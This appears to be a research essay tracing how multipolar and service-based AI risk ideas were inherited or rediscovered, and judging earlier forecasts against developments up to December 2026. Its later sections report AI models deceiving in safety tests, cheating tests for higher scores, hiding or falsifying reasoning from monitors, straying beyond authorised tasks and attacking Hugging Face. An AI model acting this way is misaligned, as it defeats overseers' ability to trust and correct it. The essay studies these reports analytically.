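The table sets out which earlier works four of the main texts cite, and which personal links their authors had.

| Text | Earlier work it cites | Earlier work it does not cite | Personal links |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drexler's report on CAIS, 2019 | Hanson's book on ems; Moravec on computer hardware | Drexler's own work from the 1980s | Same author; thanks Mark Miller, Bostrom, Dafoe, Critch and Krueger |
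| Critch and Krueger, 2020 | Bostrom, including *Superintelligence* | Drexler | Drexler had thanked both of them |
| *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, 2021 | Alexander; Zwetsloot and Dafoe; mentions gray goo | Hanson, Moravec, Drexler | Critch wrote it after ARCHES |
| Kulveit and colleagues, 2025 | Hanson, Bostrom, Alexander, Christiano, Critch | Drexler, Moravec | Krueger also co-wrote ARCHES |

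The first row shows that an author can know earlier work without citing it, so a missing citation in the other rows doesn't prove rediscovery. Drexler knew his own earlier work, but his references include neither *Engines of Creation* nor the 1988 papers on markets in computation. The only work of his own that he lists is a technical report from 2015.

A citation doesn't always show that an idea was inherited. Drexler cites a 1998 article by Moravec, but only to check an estimate of how much computing power it would take to match a human brain. Moravec had compared robot vision programs with the human retina and scaled the result up to the whole brain. The citation does not suggest that Drexler drew on Moravec's account of automated companies.

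### What Drexler took from himself

In *How Lumpy AI Services?*, Hanson traced CAIS to Drexler and Miller's 1988 papers and added that Miller had also built on them in his computer security work. Drexler thanks Miller, among others, so the two were still in touch.

In the review *Drexler on AI Risk* (2019), McCluskey points instead to Drexler's move from self-copying machines to factories. McCluskey thought CAIS takes the "self" out of self-improvement, just as the factories had taken it out of self-copying.

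Both could be right. The 1988 papers describe how separate programs can work together, and the later work on nanotechnology explains how a system can expand or improve without any one part doing everything. Hanson and McCluskey both inferred a connection from a resemblance, which would be weak evidence if strangers had written the works but is much stronger because one person wrote them all.

McCluskey also noticed where the comparison fails. Manufacturers would lose little by choosing factories over self-copying machines, but AI developers might lose something by avoiding a unified agent. If Drexler carried his thinking over from manufacturing to AI, he may have brought along an assumption that holds only for manufacturing. McCluskey suspected that Yudkowsky's opposing view was influenced by science fiction, in which one person saves or destroys the world. He did not think either man's background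 was much evidence of who was right.

Drexler traces at least one part of CAIS to around 1990, about the time of the papers with Miller and well before the current debate about AI risk. He says Marvin Minsky, the AI pioneer who chaired his doctoral committee, encouraged him then to write up a way of using game theory to get trustworthy answers from untrusted superintelligent systems. Drexler put it off for more than 25 years. The idea became his argument that people can prevent such systems from colluding.

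### From Hanson to Critch through a blog post

Critch lists earlier work that resembles his own, including Alexander's post on the ascended economy and Zwetsloot and Dafoe's paper on structural risk. He mentions neither Hanson nor Moravec. But Alexander's scenario was a variation on Hanson's, with automated companies in place of copied minds, so Critch inherited something from Hanson through Alexander, whether or not he had Hanson in mind.

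Alexander may also have influenced Critch through "Meditations on Moloch", a 2014 essay about who keeps a system going when everyone in it hates it. Several of Critch's colleagues said the production web reminded them of the essay. Critch adds it to his list, but notes that its connection to AI is less direct.

His mention of gray goo is weaker evidence than it looks. The phrase had been in general use for years, so Critch could have known it without reading Drexler's book. He brings it up as a resemblance that some readers might notice. In the same remark he mentions Philip K. Dick's "Autofac", a short story about automated factories that people cannot switch off. Dick published it in 1955, about thirty years before the first of Drexler's and Moravec's books, so the early authors may have inherited the idea too.

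One reader commented under Critch's post that its main insight was already in Drexler's work, but that nobody had cared because the report on CAIS was unreadable, though Drexler was insightful in person. If that is right, the ideas may have spread further through conversation than through the report. But Critch's post only partly matches Drexler's work, since Critch added the idea of a control loop.

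Critch's own research could also easily have led him to ask what happens when many people rely on many AI systems. In 2017, he and Russell wrote about how a machine should act when it serves several people, and in 2019 he published a mathematical result about cooperation between programs. The self-sufficient network of companies in his post seems largely inherited through Alexander, while the theory of robust processes seems mostly his own.

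### Krueger, Dafoe and Oxford

The 2025 paper by Kulveit and colleagues contains direct evidence of inheritance from Hanson. They cite *The Age of Em* in their argument when they explain that companies can copy AI workers quickly and run them without rest. They also quote Bostrom's 2002 passage on the slow erosion of human values, and they cite Alexander for the possibility that some AI systems might in effect own themselves.

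The 2025 paper does not cite Drexler, but one of its six authors, Krueger, was thanked in Drexler's CAIS report in 2019 and wrote ARCHES with Critch in 2020. Owen Cotton-Barratt appears in the acknowledgements of all three works. At least one of the six therefore probably knew of CAIS, though they may not have needed it. Drexler wrote mainly about how to organise AI systems safely, while they wrote mainly about what happens to institutions once AI does most of the work.

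The link through Kulveit himself is weaker. He had worked at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, which Bostrom directed and which published Drexler's report, so he had a good opportunity to learn about CAIS. But he is not among the roughly fifty people Drexler thanks, and a shared workplace does not show that he drew on the report.

Allan Dafoe, who ran a centre for AI governance at the same institute, is a better link between the early and later authors. His *AI governance* (2020) describes three ways of looking at advanced AI. The first is the familiar worry about a superintelligent agent. In the second, which he calls the ecology perspective, AI systems vary widely, some resembling agents and others services or corporations. The third compares AI with technologies such as steam power and electricity.

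To explain the ecology perspective, he uses Hanson's ems as an example of a world where machines have displaced people economically without a single moment of takeover, and Drexler's CAIS as an example of many narrow services instead of one general agent. He presents them as illustrations and doesn't say he got the idea from either. But readers could find both in one short essay in September 2020, six months before Critch's post.

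Later in the essay, Dafoe discusses how competition can erode human values. He brings together Bostrom's 2004 paper, Hanson's ems and the "greedy patterns" that Christiano described in 2019, and he evidently saw that they raised similar concerns. Critch thanked Dafoe for comments on ARCHES and cited his work in 2021, so Critch knew someone familiar with these earlier ideas even if he never read the essay.

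Drexler thanks the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a charity that Critch had helped to found, for paying to prepare Drexler's report for publication. This is further evidence that Critch knew about CAIS, but it doesn't show what he took from it.

Moravec is the early author with the fewest links to the later ones. Neither Critch's post nor the 2025 paper mentions him, and Drexler cites him only on hardware. His account of companies that outgrow their human owners is close to Critch's, but Moravec's companies escape into space, while Critch's stay on Earth and make themselves indispensable. Rediscovery, perhaps with some help from science fiction, is a reasonable explanation for the similarity.

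### Economists and students of organisations

The strongest candidates for rediscovery come from outside AI safety. Economists such as Korinek and Restrepo start with models of production and ask which tasks machines can do. Hanson's 1994 essay starts with a lawyer deciding whether to let someone copy her. Both lead to the conclusion that people cannot earn more than it costs to have a machine do the same work. Dafoe also treats the economists' view as separate, saying that most economists and policy analysts are closest to his third perspective, which does not require powerful agents.

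The differences in method and terminology suggest rediscovery, but it is harder to rule out that economists knew the earlier work. Hanson is an economist, and in 2001 he put his argument into a standard growth model, where other economists could find it. Economists also all learn about Malthus and Ricardo, so they may have reached similar results because they started from the same textbooks.

The two lines of work had met by 2025, when Kulveit and colleagues cited Korinek and Stiglitz on AI replacing workers and on the Malthusian competition that might follow. A reader of the 2025 paper would mainly associate this kind of competitive pressure with Korinek and Stiglitz, although Hanson had discussed it 24 years before they did.

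In one case, from the study of organisations, the dates rule out inheritance from the three early authors. In *Normal Accidents* (1984), published two years before *Engines of Creation*, the sociologist Charles Perrow argued that some systems fail because they are *tightly coupled*, meaning that their parts depend on each other so closely that a fault in one spreads before anyone can stop it. He used examples such as nuclear power stations, rather than intelligent machines, to show that a system can cause a disaster that nobody in it intends.

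In *What Multipolar Failure Looks Like*, Critch notes that Dafoe alluded to this idea in earlier work on governance. He extends it by suggesting that the growth of tight coupling is itself a robust process. People often respond to the problems tight coupling causes by adding more of it. For example, a company that runs out of parts because it keeps no stock might link its ordering software directly to its suppliers, which makes it more vulnerable to failures in their software.

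Critch's own account may also be evidence of a rediscovery. He writes that he had recently learned about *fields* in sociology, which are social settings where researchers explain what people do by the structure around them rather than by free choice or chance. This is close to his own idea of a process that gives the same result whoever carries it out. If he learned about fields after forming that idea, he rediscovered something sociologists already had. But he thanks a colleague, Thomas Krendl Gilbert, for interdisciplinary advice and help with the concept, so Gilbert may have introduced some of the sociology while Critch was developing it.

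According to Critch, the researchers who thought technically about extinction from AI in 2021 overlapped very little with those who thought technically about processes of this kind. The second group was large and included many specialists in *multi-agent reinforcement learning*, who train several AI systems together and study how alliances or the overuse of shared resources emerge. If the two groups had so little contact, similar ideas in both are good evidence of rediscovery.

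Dafoe seems to have reached the central idea through the history and sociology of technology. Kulveit and colleagues cite a 2015 paper in which he asked how far technology determines history. He argued that people may be free to make uncompetitive choices for a while, but that economic and military competition limits which choices can last. Much the same mechanism drives wages in Hanson's account and companies in Critch's. Five years later, Dafoe cited Hanson and Drexler.

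### Why the ideas returned when they did

Another possibility is that the later authors were all responding to the same events. After 2019, many companies were visibly building AI, selling it and competing for customers who adopted it quickly. This looked much more like an industry than like one machine improving itself in a laboratory. Seeing this, people who had never read the same books might have begun to worry about competition, as we would expect from Merton's account.

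The boom in AI products cannot have prompted the first half of the return, which came before it. Drexler began sharing drafts in December 2016. Drexler, Christiano, and Zwetsloot and Dafoe had all published by the end of March 2019, and Critch published his post in March 2021. ChatGPT, which made AI a mass product, came out in November 2022.

An earlier version of the explanation fits better. Drexler says he wrote his report because models of AI as a powerful agent had less and less in common with the "emerging reality" of AI. By then companies were using AI for translation, speech recognition and internet search, and cloud computing firms were advertising "AI as a service". Drexler hoped his model would seem "obvious once pointed out". If it was obvious from well-known facts, other people could have found it on their own.

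But those facts do not explain why Drexler saw a system of services in them while many others saw early steps towards a single agent. Bostrom and Yudkowsky knew about machine translation too. Drexler had been thinking about markets of specialised programs for three decades, which probably made him quicker to notice such a market.

Events after 2019 probably mattered more for the 2025 paper. Kulveit and colleagues point to pressures that already exist, such as companies opposing regulation to protect their profits, states competing over AI research, and people trying to make romantic relationships with AI more acceptable. These examples made the argument easier to take seriously, but they do not explain where it came from, because Bostrom had described the slow loss of human values in 2002 and Krueger had written about the economic displacement of people in 2020.

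A change in who studied AI risk may explain the timing better than the products do. Critch thought that researchers in the humanities and social sciences were finding and promoting most of the dangers that do not depend on a particular agent. Dafoe wanted more people like them in the field, arguing that if AI's dangers are spread over many possible situations, reducing them requires people who understand subjects like nuclear deterrence, competition law and labour markets. Political scientists and economists learn to think about competition early in their training, so they could have brought the idea into AI safety without reading any of the early authors.

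Dafoe also suggested that people worried about human extinction had usually put the single agent first because it offers a new, concrete and direct way for humanity to lose all its power. Competition works through many small decisions, and it is hard to identify any one person whose behaviour would have to change. A newcomer from political science might find such a danger familiar, because wars and arms races often have the same structure.

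## Which earlier predictions came true

A danger that looks familiar to a political scientist may still never happen. The competitive picture returned after 2019 because more people found it worth writing about, which isn't evidence that it was correct. Events may have persuaded them, but they may also have read Hanson or brought the idea from another field. A few years earlier, most of the field was writing about a single superintelligent agent, and that picture's popularity wasn't evidence for it either. Readers who look for forerunners also notice the passages that sound right today and skip the rest.

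It is fairer to judge each specific claim by whether it came true, whether it did so for the reasons its author gave, and whether a rival expected something else. A prediction made for bad reasons may come true by luck, and one that everyone shared doesn't favor any forecaster over another. Some of the broadest early claims were widely shared. Moravec, Drexler and Hanson all expected companies or states to compete over advanced machines, but so did Bostrom, whose argument about a decisive lead begins with a race.

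The table gives the position in early December 2026.

| Claim | Verdict | Main reason |
|---|---|---|
| Hanson: brain emulations could come before other human-level AI | Undecided, but now very unlikely | Trained models already do much of the work Hanson gave to ems |
| Hanson: human-level AI is a century or more away | Undecided, but now very unlikely | Seven years brought far more progress than the forecast allowed |
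| Hanson: no project suddenly gets far ahead. Yudkowsky and Bostrom: one may | Undecided | Public models are close together, but the strongest models are private |
| Drexler: automated research is the main route to advanced AI | Borne out so far | AI already speeds up AI research a good deal |
| Drexler: general ability comes from many specialised modules. Yudkowsky: from one general learner | Drexler refuted, Yudkowsky borne out | One training process prepares a model for most tasks |
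| Drexler: general agents add little value | Refuted for agents in general, undecided for self-modifying ones | Companies build general agents and customers use them |
| Bostrom and Yudkowsky: individual systems will have aims nobody wanted | Borne out for unwanted behaviour, undecided for lasting aims | Models cheat and deceive in tests, but may not have long-term goals |

### Hanson's ems and Hanson's timetable

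Hanson's economy of copied workers depends on people learning to emulate brains before they can build other machines that do human work. He offered this as a possibility worth studying. Nobody has yet emulated a human brain, while trained models write software and prove theorems. Someone could still emulate a brain before trained models match people at everything, but that would be very surprising.

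Hanson thought emulation might come first because it does not require anyone to understand how a brain thinks. His reasoning has held up better than his scenario. Developers did build capable systems without that understanding, but they did it by training them, so emulation lost the advantage he thought might put it first. Pachocki (2026), writing as OpenAI's chief scientist in *Perplexity and Intelligence*, says that the many techniques of modern AI mostly harness the intelligence produced by training a predictor on a very large body of data, a simple process that is hard to interpret.

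In AI Impacts' *Conversation with Robin Hanson* (September 2019), Hanson said he expected human-level AI to take at least a century, and perhaps several. Bergal (2019), one of the interviewers, noted that AI researchers usually said about fifty years, and thought this difference explained much of Hanson's disagreement with people who worried about AI risk.

Hanson had reasons to distrust the fifty-year estimate. In a survey, researchers' dates for most people losing their jobs were about twice as far off as their dates for computers being able to do nearly everything. Hanson thought people give confident, simple answers to abstract questions and remember the difficulties only when they think about something specific. He preferred to ask experienced researchers how far their own specialty had come in twenty years. He also thought the boom of the 2010s looked much like earlier ones, each of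 which also had astonishing demonstrations.

If human-level AI were equally likely to arrive in any year, with an average wait of 200 years, the chance would be 0.5% a year, or about 3.4% over the seven years to 2026. Hanson thought even that chance was too high for the near future, because progress comes mostly in small steps and people could tell that human-level AI was not close.

By late 2026, a mathematician at Anthropic had used an unreleased version of the company's Claude model to prove the Riemann hypothesis, open for more than 150 years. Mills (2026) mentions the proof in an Axios report, *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe*, and adds that even Anthropic's and OpenAI's internal models do not yet far surpass people in virtually every field. Machines still can't do every job, and wages have not collapsed. Hanson's forecast therefore can't fail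 outright until human-level AI arrives, but it is hard to believe that this will take until 2119. Moravec's 1988 guess that robots with human intelligence would be common within fifty years looks much more plausible.

Hanson went wrong partly because he expected intelligence to consist of many tools, none of them fully general. Progress would then come one tool at a time, and specialists' experience with their own problems would be a good guide to it. Instead, one kind of training improved performance on many problems at once, including some that had stumped specialists for years.

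Hanson told his interviewers that examples of single innovations that greatly improved a system could change his mind. Reasoning models, which companies introduced in 2024 and train to work through a problem before answering, are now a good candidate. According to *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (begun in 2024), the best scores on a broad index of AI ability began to rise about twice as fast at around that time.

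Because of this timetable, Hanson thought it was too early to build up a field of AI safety, and he compared doing so to asking people in the year 1000 to prepare for nuclear war. He expected concrete signs of trouble to appear before it was too late. Signs have appeared, but researchers who waited for them would have had to build their field while the technology was changing every few months.

### One general learner

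Drexler published his report on AI services in January 2019, a month before OpenAI's first paper on GPT-2, an early large language model. In 2023, he reviewed the report section by section. He thought its abstract model still fitted well, even though the technology was quite unlike anything he had anticipated. He had imagined specialised systems providing specialised services, but a single general technology could provide many of those services.

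He also conceded that language models had considerably, though not decisively, weakened his argument that one general agent with every ability would be more complicated than a set of services. Given these models, he wrote, general agents might be easier to build than he had thought. He added that a model with no goals of its own can still play the part of someone who has them, and so could be made to attempt the worst things people had feared from agents.

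Drexler still defended the idea of AI services. General ability makes specialisation easier, because developers adapt a general model to a particular job through further training and instructions, making it cheaper and more reliable at that job. He expected the best systems to use several models, even for language work. Services that deal directly with people would coordinate the others, so that the whole system would do roughly what an obedient general agent would do. He expected failures to be milder because each part would have a limited aim.

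This keeps the conclusion but gives up much of what made the original model informative. Ngo and Shah correctly doubted that general ability would come from parts that people build separately, though they never denied that AI would provide services. *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing* (Raschka, 2026) describes the usual recipe as having three stages. Training on a huge body of text gives the model knowledge, further training lets it use that knowledge, and a *harness*, the software around the model, lets it apply the knowledge to a task. The later stages involve plenty of specialisation, but they all build on one general learner.

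The single-agent writers expected a general learner, so they pass two parts of the test, but their reasons hold up less well. The method for building one turned out to be simple enough to describe in a sentence, but it only works with an enormous amount of text. In their 2008 debate, Yudkowsky was closer to right about how few ideas it would take, and Hanson was closer about how much content a system would have to absorb.

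### What general agents are good for

In a report chapter titled "AGI agents offer no compelling value", Drexler argued that people get value from the services a system performs, and that a collection of services could provide all of that value with better opportunities for checks. In 2023 he still knew of no persuasive argument that unified agents were worth more, though he thought people would probably build them anyway.

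Since then, general agents have become a normal way to use AI, including for long software jobs. Live Science reported in September 2026 that about 10,000 OpenAI agents had solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a famous question about the equations of fluid flow, in 88 hours. Agents have also done damage. Mills attributes an attack on Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models, to unreleased models.

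The value Drexler missed in general agents is mostly convenience. A customer who wants a program usually has only a rough idea of it. Much of the work is dividing the job into well-defined tasks, choosing a service for each and combining the results, and a general agent does this too. Ngo made nearly the same point in 2019 about writing an essay.

Drexler's more careful claim was that agents that strongly modify themselves would add little. Today's agents mostly don't modify themselves this way. A company trains a model, releases it, and later replaces it with another, much as Drexler described when he separated learning from competence. His claim could still be true, but nobody has built an agent that would adequately test it.

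### Research that speeds up research

Drexler's most accurate prediction was that developers would automate AI research one task at a time, with each improvement speeding up the rest and no system having to rewrite itself. His main example in 2023 was language models that produce training data for other language models.

Three years later, METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, measured how much AI was speeding up research overall at one company, in *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Lorica (2026) summarises the work in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. A small team spent 11 weeks studying performance data, computing power, staffing and staff surveys, and interviewed about 15 employees. They estimated that Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as before, and tentatively attributed 80%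 of the current acceleration to help from AI.

The estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 times the earlier pace, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and it falls to 1.4 when the analysis includes other companies' models. Outsiders can't check the 80% figure because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying that it could help other developers.

If the doubling is real, Anthropic's researchers must be getting much more than twice as much done. Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, explains why, and the reasoning goes roughly like this:

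1. AI improves through more computing power and through better methods. Suppose each used to contribute one unit of progress a year, for a total of two. If computing power still contributes one, methods have to contribute three to bring the total to four. Cotra allows for a range of two to three times the old rate.
2. Finding better methods takes researchers' work and also computers for experiments. If both matter equally, progress grows with the square root of the work. Doubling it then takes four times as much work, and tripling it takes nine times as much.
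3. Researchers make the easy discoveries first, so keeping up the faster pace takes still more. Cotra guesses that the total is about ten times, while Anthropic's staff informally estimated twelve.

Each step rests on a simple assumption, so the figure of ten could be far off. But even a much smaller figure would support Drexler's claim that automated research is the main route to more advanced AI, and for the reason he gave. Yudkowsky had expected the decisive step to be a system that redesigns itself, whereas models in 2026 help people build the next model.

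The evidence is less favourable to Drexler's picture of where this would happen. He imagined an industry of separate tools, but here the same few general models help with many kinds of research inside one company, which uses the best of them before anyone else can. This is closer to UberTool, a firm Hanson invented in 2008 to show how unlikely such a firm was. Unlike UberTool, Anthropic and OpenAI sell a great deal to the public.

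Nobody knows yet whether the process will sustain itself. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, asks whether AI progress would keep accelerating if computing power stayed the same. Better models do more research, but each discovery may be harder than the last. Davidson took METR's findings as strong evidence that AI will soon fully automate AI research, and as moderate evidence for an intelligence explosion afterwards. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* ("RSI" stands for recursive self-improvement), stresses that METR saw no bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration. Yudkowsky and Hanson could not settle the same question about the strength of the feedback in 2008. Companies now have data on it, but they keep much of it private.

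### Has anyone pulled ahead?

The evidence from models the public can use favors Hanson's side of the argument. *Introducing Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Willison, 2026) reports October scores on an index that combines many tests. Anthropic's best model scored 58, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot scored 55, and the best models from OpenAI and Google each scored 53.

Kimi is also an open-weight model, so anyone has been able to download it since November. Raschka measured how far behind such models were at release by checking when a closed model had first reached the same score. Llama 3.1 was 71 days behind in 2024, and later flagship models were between 64 and 175 days behind. On a different index, Epoch AI found an average gap of four months since January 2026. The gap used to be much larger. In the comparison by the research firm SemiAnalysis, the open model Llama 2 scored 39.9 and GPT-3.5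 Turbo scored 75.7.

The leader among closed models has also changed. nostalgebraist points out that OpenAI accounted for most of the faster progress at first, after 2024. Anthropic's models didn't speed up until late 2025, when their pace of progress also roughly doubled and they caught up. If both companies sped up by training models to reason, as nostalgebraist suspects, a large innovation gave one project a lead for about a year and then reached its rival. That would be close to what Hanson expected, though the innovation was larger than he thought normal. It would also mean that METR gave AI too much credit for Anthropic's acceleration.

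Few companies lead the field, however. A review of 2025 in the newsletter Interconnects listed four substantive providers of closed models, compared with a crowded market for open ones. Four companies are enough for a multipolar world as people usually define it, but Hanson had in mind a much larger community of builders and users.

Public scores also leave out models that companies haven't released. Mills, drawing on more than two dozen sources, reports that Anthropic and OpenAI both have unreleased models far more powerful than their public ones. Raschka's figure of about three months for the best open model's lag in December 2026 compares only public models. If a company had already been using a stronger model privately for four months, open models would be about seven months behind what that company could do. Some people at the companies want to stop releasing their best models. If that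 happens, public rankings will show a close race even if the companies are far apart.

A lead of the same length is also worth more when progress is faster. Developers measure how well a model predicts text by its *log-perplexity*, the average negative logarithm of the probability it gave to each correct next word or piece of a word. A lower figure means better prediction. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026) reports that OpenAI's figure fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026, and by about 0.156 a year after that. This means the typical probability that the models gave to the correct word or piece rose by about 2% a year in the first period and about 17% a year in the second.

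In 93 days, progress at the old rate lowered log-perplexity by about 0.006, while progress at the new rate lowers it by about 0.040. A competitor who stays three months behind would therefore be about seven times as far behind on this measure. Bostrom made the same point about a project whose lead of a few months becomes decisive when progress speeds up.

This acceleration may not last, or may not come from AI at all. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI had failed for two years to train larger base models, and that when it solved the problem around March 2026, two years of ordinary human research and a stock of unused computing power produced gains at the same time. The measure is also incomplete. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, published Anthropic's own figures in reply to OpenAI's and pointed out that they don't cover the later stage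 of training in which models learn to solve scientific problems and write code.

Hanson has been right about the years up to 2026, but Yudkowsky's prediction was mainly about what happens once AI drives its own improvement, and that has only just begun. Kaplan takes the possibility seriously and insists that companies must avoid self-improvement without human oversight. If one company pulls far ahead, Yudkowsky and Bostrom will have been right on the point most important to their argument. If two companies pull far ahead together, neither side will have predicted it very well, because there would be no singleton, but the rest of the world would have little more say than under one.

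### Systems with unwanted aims

The single-agent writers also predicted that individual systems would have goals their makers did not intend, and the companies' own tests now give this some support. Reuters reported in September 2026 that OpenAI had shelved a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, after internal safety tests. According to the Wall Street Journal, the model was more deceptive and had more trouble keeping to authorised tasks. Mills's sources describe models that get around safety rules when cheating earns a higher score, and others that hide their reasoning or falsify it for the people monitoring them.

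Drexler had expected optimisation for efficiency to keep systems focused on their tasks. But when a test is imperfect, cheating can be the most efficient way to get a good score, and optimisation then trains the system to cheat.

Hanson's view of this problem has also held up poorly. In the 2019 interview, he took Christiano to be saying that very intelligent workers are harder to control, though by Hanson's account Christiano said he had not meant this. Hanson replied that economists have long studied such relationships and had not found that clever agents make the problem worse. The 2026 reports suggest that it does get worse with AI, since more capable models are better at finding ways to cheat and at concealing them.

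But Bostrom and Yudkowsky deserve only part of the credit. Bostrom's argument about self-protection and gathering resources applies to systems with long-term goals, and a model that cheats on a programming test may have no such goal, only a habit that training rewarded. Christiano's 2019 account fits the evidence better, since it described training that rewards whatever scores well and systems that learn to pass tests of good behaviour. It also described a world with many such systems, where a takeover by one was not the main danger. Bad behaviour by individual systems is therefore evidence against Drexler's optimism, but not much evidence that a single agent will dominate.

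### Ten thousand agents, or one?

The 10,000 agents that worked on the Navier–Stokes problem are hard to place in either picture. They divided up a difficult job, as Drexler's services would. But they belonged to one company and worked towards one goal, which makes them look more like a single agent that can do an enormous amount of work.

How many actors the 10,000 agents are depends on why someone is counting. An employer estimating how much work they can do should count all 10,000, as Hanson counted ems when he worked out wages. Someone who wants to know who holds power should count the people or systems that can redirect the agents or shut them down, which here probably means one company. Bostrom's definition of a singleton allows for this, because a single decision-making power can contain any number of parts. If the agents began to pursue a shared aim of their own, there would still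 be one actor, but it would be the agents as a group instead of the company.

For safety, the important thing is how alike they are. Suppose N agents each check the same result, and their errors have a correlation of ρ. Averaging their judgments is then only as reliable as averaging the judgments of

N / (1 + (N − 1)ρ)

independent checkers. With 10,000 agents and a correlation of just 0.1, this comes to about ten. Adding more copies barely helps, because the number can never rise above 1/ρ. Drexler noted in 2023 that developers can make copies differ by giving them different training and instructions, which would lower the correlation. But copies may still share whatever faults they had before anyone tried to make them different.

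Copies of one model can also work against each other. If two companies in a dispute both hire Claude to negotiate, each copy is supposed to serve its own client. Hanson expected something similar of ems, since copies of the same person would compete for jobs. But if the model has a hidden fault, every copy has it. A world with millions of agents made by four companies would be multipolar when the agents bargain, but it could fail in only a few different ways, each of which would affect a large part of the economy at once.
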